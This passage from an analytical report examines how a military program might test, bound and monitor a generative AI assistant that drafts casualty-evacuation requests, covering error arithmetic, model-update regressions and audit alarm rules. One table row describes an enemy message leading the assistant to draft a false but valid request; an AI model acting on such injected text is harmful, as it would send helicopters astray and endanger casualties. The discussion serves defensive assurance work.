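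A planner would find that check hard to do at DASH 2's speeds. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If each took one minute to check, a single problem would take five hours, and at 70 percent validity, 90 of the 300 solutions would be invalid. In practice the planner would look at only a few, so testers need to know how good those few are and whether the planner can recognise the bad ones.

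In DASH 3, people and machines produced complete courses of action, which are plans that set out which forces do what and in what order. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's main figures. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines could produce plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best machine's plans met the same standard. The organisers observed no hallucinations.

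The 48 percent figure shows that the existing method may be poor, and that demanding perfection from its replacement could leave commanders with something worse. But the 97 percent figure describes only the best system. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that "at least one" algorithm made fewer errors than people. The Air Force did not say how many plans either percentage was based on, and it gave no equivalent percentage for plans that people had checked and corrected. People also had to insert weather effects by hand, although weather had caused mistakes in DASH 2. The experiments therefore support the claim that software can produce plausible plans quickly, but they don't show how often an officer would approve a bad one.

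The best-known accuracy figures for Maven have a similar gap. War on the Rocks reports that in 2024 Maven correctly identified objects 60 percent of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The evaluations tested object recognition in imagery, not a generative model. War on the Rocks calls the figures the most recent public data, so Maven may have improved since. Even a tool that is less accurate than its users can be valuable if it shows them where to look. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. To judge such a team, a buyer would need the error rate of the people and Maven working together, as well as Maven's own.

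### Limits built around the model

Engineers can reduce what they must prove about a model by restricting what it can do. The evacuation headquarters could use four kinds of limit:

- **Fixed output format.** The model fills in named fields instead of writing free text. The location must be a valid grid reference, the priority must be one of three words, and each statement about hazards must quote the transcript.
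- **Rule-based checks.** Ordinary software compares the digits with the transcript, the pickup point with a map and the call sign with a list of units.
- **Restricted permissions.** The assistant can write one draft. It can't send, change or cancel a request.
- **A simpler fallback.** If a check fails or the model is too slow, the operator gets a blank form and fills it in by hand.

These limits are conventional software with clear requirements, so engineers can apply the usual level of rigour and coverage measures to them. Restricted permissions are especially effective. If the assistant has no means of cancelling a flight, testers only have to show that the permissions work, rather than that no prompt could make it cancel one.

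Some harmful errors would still get past every automatic limit:

| Harmful error | Limit that usually catches it | Version that passes every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits of the grid reference are swapped | Comparison with the transcript | The speech-recognition software misheard a digit, and the wrong point is still inside the unit's area |
| The draft gives the coordinates of the wrong village | Comparison with the unit's area on the map | Two villages with the same name lie inside that area |
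| The draft says "site clear" though the caller never mentioned the site | Required quotation from the transcript | The caller said "not clear", and the draft quotes only "clear" |
| The draft omits power lines | List of hazard words to find in the transcript | The caller said "cables strung across the north end" |
| The draft lists an urgent casualty as routine | Rule that heavy bleeding is always urgent | The caller describes symptoms that only a medic would recognise as urgent |
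| An enemy's message tells the assistant to cancel a flight | Restricted permissions | The message leads it to draft a false but valid request |

Testers can't multiply the miss rates of the automatic limits and the operators to estimate how many errors will get past both, because both tend to catch the same obvious errors. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 20 harmful errors. The limits alone would catch 14, and rested operators alone would catch 18. If the operators' 18 include all 14 that the limits catch, two errors remain with or without the limits. Multiplying the miss rates, 30 percent and 10 percent, would give an estimate of only 0.6 errors.

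Now suppose the operators are tired and catch only 12 of the 20 errors: ten that the limits would also catch and two that they wouldn't. Eight errors get through without the limits, and four get through with them. In this example, the limits add nothing to a rested operator's accuracy but halve the errors that get past a tired one. Only a test of the whole system under both conditions would show this difference.

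The limits also produce false alarms. If they flag seven of the ten bad drafts and 5 percent of the sound ones each day, operators will see about 32 warnings, of which 25 are false. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, and operators who learn to dismiss the map warning will also dismiss it when it is correct.

### Can a bounded system be safe if the model is not?

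Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the military is accepting commercial general-purpose models on evidence that would not meet the standards of established safety engineering. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They start from the principle that safety is meaningless without a risk threshold, a level of risk above which somebody must act. Elected representatives, regulators and experts worked out such thresholds over many years for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. Engineers then had to show that each system stayed within them in its particular use.

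Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have reversed this process by proposing their own thresholds and substituting "capabilities evaluations" for tests of a specific use. They contrast this with aviation, where nobody certifies a generic vehicle. A model's score on general puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can select targets or command forces. They add that models behave unpredictably in situations that differ from their training data, that such situations are common in war, and that errors accumulate when one AI system feeds another.

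The safety integrity levels used for protective systems are an example of established thresholds. Level 1 allows a system to fail on 1 to 10 percent of the occasions when it has to act, and level 4 on 0.001 to 0.01 percent. Some published error rates for language models are too high even for level 1. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which leading models hallucinated in roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries.

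An advocate of the evacuation assistant could reply that the threshold applies to the whole system. Copying a location from a transcript is much easier than recalling obscure facts, and the limits and the operator can stop the model's errors before they affect the helicopter. Khlaaf and West's own framework allows this argument, because it counts risk reductions from "system-level or operational mitigations" and requires assessments to address specific uses.

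The reply's success depends on how often the assistant makes harmful errors and how many of them the safeguards catch. Suppose the headquarters tolerates one wrong request in 10,000. If the assistant makes harmful errors in 2 percent of drafts, the safeguards must reduce them by a factor of 200. Rested operators who catch 90 percent of errors reduce them by a factor of ten, and the automatic limits in the example above add no further reduction, so the error rate is still 20 times what the headquarters tolerates. If the assistant makes only one harmful error in 1,000 drafts, the operators' factor of ten is enough.

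The reply also works better for some fields than for others. Simple software can reliably detect when the digits in a draft differ from those in the transcript, whatever the model does, but no simple rule can determine whether an unusual set of symptoms is urgent. The acquisition program could therefore accept the assistant for locations and call signs, and have operators enter the priority themselves. The headquarters would then have much less to prove, although the system would do less than the one the supplier demonstrated.

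Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a fair objection to comparing averages, since an operator and the assistant could have equal error rates even if the operator typically misplaced a landing site by a few hundred metres and the assistant by 45 kilometres. But a commander who refuses the assistant still has to send helicopters, using sites plotted by hand. A program can therefore require both a fixed limit on the most dangerous errors and a result no worse than people achieve without the assistant.

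The most persuasive part of the argument is that someone other than the developer should set the limit before testing begins. If the program chose "one in 10,000" after seeing that the assistant had achieved it, meeting that limit would not justify accepting the assistant.

### Joining the claims to the evidence

An assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects each claim about a system to its evidence, as Britain's safety cases do for claims about safety. Khlaaf and West mention a common notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, and the use of "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. Looking for defeaters counteracts the temptation to collect only favourable evidence.

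For the evacuation assistant, the main claim might be that at most one approved request in 10,000 contains a harmful error when trained operators use it for English reports of a single casualty. It could depend on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one draft in 1,000 contains a harmful error | 2,995 clean drafts from separate, representative reports | The reviewers missed errors |
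| Operators catch at least 90 percent of harmful errors | Planted errors in a realistic exercise | The planted errors were easier to spot than the assistant's own |
| The assistant can't send, change or cancel requests | Tests and inspection of its permissions | An administrator's account gives it wider access |
| Operators can take over when it fails | Timed drills with the blank form | The drills took place on a quiet day |

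The argument multiplies the assistant's error rate of one in 1,000 by the 10 percent of errors that operators miss. This is valid only if operators catch 90 percent of the errors the assistant actually makes. If testers are 95 percent confident in each of the first two claims, the risk that at least one is wrong could also be as high as 10 percent.

If nobody can rule out a defeater, the program should narrow its main claim. For example, if operators caught 90 percent of planted errors at 50 reports an hour but only 60 percent during a surge, the program could accept the assistant for normal traffic and switch to telephone calls and blank forms when the queue grew too long. It would also have to test that changeover.

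## Model updates and monitoring after acceptance

An acceptance result applies only to the system tested. For the hypothetical evacuation assistant, that means one model version with its settings, standing instructions, retrieved documents and speech-recognition software, used by trained operators on a known mix of reports. The acceptance record should list all of these and give the exact model version, not just the product name.

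If the supplier hosts the model, the program usually can't keep the accepted version for long. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business systems, says suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A program with its own copy on a government server could keep it longer, but the reports the model receives would still change with the war.

### Which changes require a new test

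A re-test trigger is a change or event that, by prior rule, requires the program to repeat some or all of its acceptance tests. These triggers are invented for the assistant:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Everything, including parallel running and the exercise with operators |
| Edited standing instructions | All stored reports with agreed answers, plus new reports that bear on the edit. The exercise too, if drafts look different to operators |
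| New settings, server software or hardware | A replay of stored prompts. If the drafts are identical, testing can stop there |
| New place names or other retrieved documents | Tests of the location field, especially villages that share a name |
| New speech-recognition software | Tests that start from recordings, not transcripts |
| New region, language or mix of reports | New trials in the affected categories |
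| New screen, shift pattern or operator training | The exercise with planted errors |
| An alarm from monitoring, or a helicopter sent to the wrong place | A replay of the faulty drafts, then new reports of the same kind |
| Six months without any other trigger | A small new sample of reports and a short exercise |

*AI Assurance* notes that one query may pass through several prompts, such as one that checks it for safety and another that rewrites it. It adds that each of these prompts needs new tests when the model changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and a new set that reflects changed conditions.

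Some changes come without notice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests "canary" cases, which are fixed prompts whose answers reveal a change in the model's behaviour. The headquarters could send the assistant the same 50 stored reports every night. If the assistant's configuration normally gives identical drafts for identical prompts, one altered word would show that somebody had changed the system.

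### Better on average, worse on particular tasks

An update can raise a model's average score while making it worse at some tasks it used to do well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 public test questions, 50 times each, with all other settings the same. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

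| Update | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

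With GPT-5.5, accuracy fell from 71.3 to 68.1 percent on the 57 medical questions in the knowledge test. It also halved on the military science questions, though there were only four of them. A program that checked only averages would still have accepted the model on all three tests.

Asking each question once would have missed more than half of the regressions. Across all the comparisons, which included a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, Xu and Wu found 202 cases of a question getting reliably worse. When they drew one answer at random from each model, only 87 of those cases went from a correct answer to a wrong one, and ten appeared to improve. Testers of the evacuation assistant should therefore run the most dangerous stored reports many times on both versions.

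The results also depend on how strictly testers judge format. Sol's loss on following instructions shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small differences in layout. An operator might not care if a new version put a space inside a grid reference, but the program that compares digits might reject every draft, so testers should report both the strict and the lenient scores.

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be for a simple copying task. Their study covers only one company's models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar format problems in a small manual trial of Claude versions. Some added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day but failed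 one of them the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change at the supplier, although random variation could also explain the difference.

It would help to know in advance which reports an update will make worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in six updates of small open models, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift in the model's internal calculations. No sign worked for every task and update. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence predicted which answers would get worse well when they considered only questions the old model had answered correctly, but poorly when they didn't use that information. In service, nobody knows beforehand which of the old model's answers are correct.

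Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This restored some answers that the update had broken but undid some of the update's corrections. In the best of the three examples they highlight, accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The evacuation program can't rely on such a filter to make an update safe, so it has to test the update.

### Whether re-testing fits into 30 days

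The assistant's original fielding plan takes longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. An update to a system that the headquarters already uses could go faster, because the test set, the scoring guide and the trained operators already exist. One possible schedule is:

| Days | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Stored reports, repeated runs, hostile inputs, format and speed checks | Software, with experts reading the drafts it flags |
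| 4 to 17 | Old and new versions draft from the same live reports | Software and reviewers, while operators work with the old version |
| 18 and 19 | Exercise with planted errors at the pace of a mass-casualty attack | All ten desks |
| 20 to 24 | The new version in use at four desks | Operators and a second checker |
| 25 to 30 | Reserve for small repairs, then wider release | Program manager and testers |

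One desk takes 20 days to handle 1,000 reports, and four desks take five. The shorter period covers fewer shifts and less varied weather, and a faulty version used at four desks would affect four times as many casualties each day.

Running both versions on live reports greatly reduces the reading, because reviewers need to examine only the drafts that differ. *RADE* measures the share of requests for which two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or referring the request to a person. *RADE* notes that this misses a changed answer if the type of outcome stays the same, so the headquarters should directly compare the location, priority and hazards in the two drafts. If the drafts differed for 2 percent of the 7,000 reports, reviewers would have 140 pairs to examine. At four minutes a pair, that would take about nine hours, compared with 233 hours to read all 7,000 new drafts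 at two minutes each.

The old version's drafts also vary from run to run. If two runs of it differed on 1.5 percent of reports, most of the 140 differences would have little to do with the update. Testers should first measure this rate by running the old version twice. They should also read a sample of the pairs that agree.

Two weeks is long enough to reveal a large deterioration but not a small one. An old version that makes one harmful error in 1,000 drafts would make about seven such errors in that time. A new version that is five times worse would make about 35, which reviewers would be very unlikely to miss. One that is 50 percent worse would make ten or eleven, and chance could easily produce that difference.

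The schedule works only if nothing serious fails. A new model may need different instructions, and each rewrite restarts the program from the first day. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a procedure. Even the shorter time would use up about half the 30 days. If the tests overrun, the headquarters should keep the old version.

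Kane and Chaudhry argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that squeezing evaluation into 30 days is self-defeating, because operators stop trusting a model whose faults nobody has identified and work around it. They add that by August 2026 the department had still not set up the testing sandbox or the cross-functional evaluation team that Congress had authorised, although the deadlines had passed. A program office that wants to meet the 30-day target would have to pay for its own reviewers and keep them on between updates.

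### What the Pentagon requires of AI in service

The Pentagon's AI test manual, DoDM 5000.101, excludes generative models, but its rules for fielded systems would suit the evacuation assistant. Under paragraph 3.7.a, the program manager must plan for maintenance after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger new operational tests and reports. The manager also needs a strategy to keep field inputs from harming the model's behaviour.

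Paragraph 4.3.b requires the test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment and to automate as much of the repeat testing as they can. They must support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also make it possible to detect data drift in time.

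The manual lets each program choose the method, thresholds and frequency of its checks. One program could check for drift every hour and another every quarter, and both could claim to comply. For the assistant, the safer mode could be the blank form that operators fill in by hand.

Data drift is a change in a system's inputs from those used in testing. Suppose 3 percent of reports, or about 15 a day, came through an interpreter during the acceptance test. Chance alone would produce 30 or more on fewer than one day in 1,000, so a count of 30 would suggest that the mix had changed. The program could then run new trials with interpreters before the drafts caused any harm. Counting known categories won't reveal a new kind of report, so somebody should also track how many reports fit none of them.

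### What to monitor

Some of the useful evidence is available at once, and some may never arrive:

| What to record | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the number of casualties and the kind of caller | At once | A new mix of reports may be harmless |
| Outputs, such as the share marked urgent, empty fields and failed checks | At once | The totals can stay the same while individual drafts get worse |
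| Operators' corrections | At once | Fewer corrections can mean better drafts or less careful operators |
| Audits, in which reviewers compare drafts with recordings | Within a day or two | Reviewers miss some errors |
| Outcomes, such as whether the crew found the casualty | Days or months later, or never | Many other things affect the result |

Simple counts of outputs can catch faults that raise no error message. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose developers had to replace a model, and found silent failures in 14 of 180 confirmed replacements. One application handled its missing model by identifying every dog as a golden retriever. If the assistant's software filled the hazard field with "none reported" whenever the model failed to respond, that phrase would suddenly appear in far more drafts than usual.

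The number of errors operators correct is harder to interpret. At its accepted error rate, the assistant makes ten harmful errors in 20 days, and operators correct nine of them. If the error rate doubled and tired operators caught only 45 percent, they would still correct nine, but 11 wrong requests would get through instead of one. The headquarters therefore has to keep measuring the catch rate with planted errors. The Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, also tells programs to watch for "deskilling", a loss of human skill. Timed drills with the blank form would show whether operators can still work without the assistant.

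Outcomes would be the best evidence, but they can be missing or unclear. A crew that finds nobody at the landing site may locate the unit by radio and never report the wrong grid reference. If a casualty whom the assistant marked routine dies, doctors may not know whether faster evacuation would have saved him. A pilot who avoids a site because of a false warning never learns that it was safe. In targeting, a destroyed building may leave little evidence of who was inside. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the Iran campaign were correct.

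Outside reviewers see less of the evidence when a model runs on an isolated or classified network. A headquarters that loses its link for ten days accumulates 5,000 drafts that they can't see, and it can't receive repairs or warnings. On a classified network, the supplier may not be allowed to read the faulty drafts unless its engineers have clearances, which Kane and Chaudhry say take most of a year. The headquarters should have its own reviewers and enough storage for complete prompts and drafts. It could send out daily error counts when it can't send the reports themselves. Isolation does help testers in one way, because nobody can remotely change a model on a network with no outside connection.

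On any network, the headquarters should record the model and prompt versions used for each draft and keep the raw output, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends for medical language models.

### The arithmetic of a daily audit

Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen drafts a day. At two minutes each, this takes nearly seven hours, or about one person's working day. The formula behind the zero-failure rule also gives their chance of finding at least one harmful error, assuming that they miss nothing:

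| Share of drafts with a harmful error | Chance of finding one in a day (200 drafts) | Chance of finding one in three days (600 drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the accepted rate | 18% | 45% |
| 0.5%, five times the accepted rate | 63% | 95% |

A single error is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. At the accepted error rate, halting the assistant whenever an audit found an error would mean a halt about every five and a half days. But waiting for several errors in one day can miss a real increase. The earlier rule, which halts the assistant after four or more harmful errors in a day, assumes that reviewers check all 500 drafts. If they check only 200, the chance of detecting a tenfold rise in errors on the first day falls from 73 to 14 percent.

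Reviewers can use their time more efficiently by also reading every report of five or more casualties. There are only about ten a day, but at the accepted error rate those ten contain an average of 0.3 harmful errors in total, compared with 0.2 in the random sample of 200. They can't replace the random sample, because an update might worsen only the drafts for single casualties. Reviewers need to record the two sets of results separately, because combining them would make the overall error rate look too high.

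### Trading delay against false alarms

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over several days, so a run of slightly bad days can raise an alarm even if none of them is alarming alone. For the random audit, the headquarters would update a score each evening:

new score = old score + harmful errors found today − 0.5

The score cannot fall below zero. Reviewers expect to find 0.2 errors a day at the accepted error rate and one a day at five times that rate. The standard formula for the daily deduction divides the difference between these two numbers by the natural logarithm of their ratio, which gives 0.8 / 1.61, or about 0.5. On a typical day, the score therefore falls if the assistant is working as accepted and rises if its error rate is five times as high.

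Suppose the score starts at zero and the alarm level is 2. One error on Monday raises the score to 0.5, and a clean Tuesday returns it to zero. One error on Wednesday raises it to 0.5 again, and two on Thursday bring it to 2, which sets off the alarm.

The alarm level determines how often the chart raises a false alarm and how long it takes to notice a real change. These averages assume that errors occur independently and that the score starts at zero:

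| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm at the accepted rate | Average time to an alarm at five times the accepted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 5.5 days | 1.6 days |
| Score of 1.5 | 46 days | 3.3 days |
| Score of 2 | 124 days | 4.4 days |
| Score of 3 | About 640 days | 6.4 days |

At five times the accepted rate, the assistant makes 2.5 harmful errors a day. With an alarm level of 2, it would make about 11 errors before the alarm went off, and operators who catch nine out of ten would miss about one. Raising the alarm level to 3 would let through about 0.5 more errors on average, but would cut false alarms from about three a year to one every 21 months.

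The better level depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm halts the assistant, a level of 3 avoids needless disruption. If it only makes reviewers read the day's other 300 drafts, a level of 2 is worth the extra false alarms. The headquarters could use both, with 2 triggering the extra reading and 3 triggering a halt. At a level of 2, the chart would detect a tenfold rise in about two days on average, even though reviewers see fewer than half the drafts.

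The figures become unreliable when errors come in clusters. If three units in the same valley use an unfamiliar abbreviation, one misunderstanding could cause several errors in a day and set off the alarm, even though the assistant hasn't changed. That alarm is still useful, because those units need the problem fixed. Errors that reviewers miss are a greater danger, because the score would stay low while the assistant got worse.

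### Continuous authorisation concerns security

Some programs also monitor software continuously to keep their security authorisation. An ordinary authority to operate is based on a review of the system at a single point in time, and Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. Under a Department of Defense memo (2022), a team seeking continuous authorisation must show that it constantly monitors its security controls, can respond to cyberattacks in real time, and builds its software by an approved method.

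The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* require a team seeking continuous authorisation to already have an ordinary authorisation with no "high" or "very high" security findings. Assessors then examine the team's development platform, processes and people. After approval, monitoring tools send an alert when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, and cybersecurity staff investigate. If the problem is serious enough, they can start a review, and the chief information security officer can revoke the continuous authorisation. A qualified outside party must also try to break into the system within 90 days, and then once a year.

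Continuous authorisations have no expiry date, according to MeriTalk. Some details may change because the criteria build on a risk framework that the Pentagon has since replaced, as MeriTalk reports in *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*.

A continuous security authorisation, like any other security authorisation, does not show that the evacuation assistant's drafts are correct. If a new model version began changing "not clear to land" to "clear to land", vulnerability scans would still pass and no intruder would appear in the logs.

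Continuous authorisation can increase this risk, because it removes a delay during which testers might have found the fault. Kane and Chaudhry support faster security approval for models that change often, provided that independent evaluation of what the model can do remains a separate check. The evacuation program could enforce that check through its release software, which would block the installation of any model version, instructions or place-name list without a matching acceptance record.
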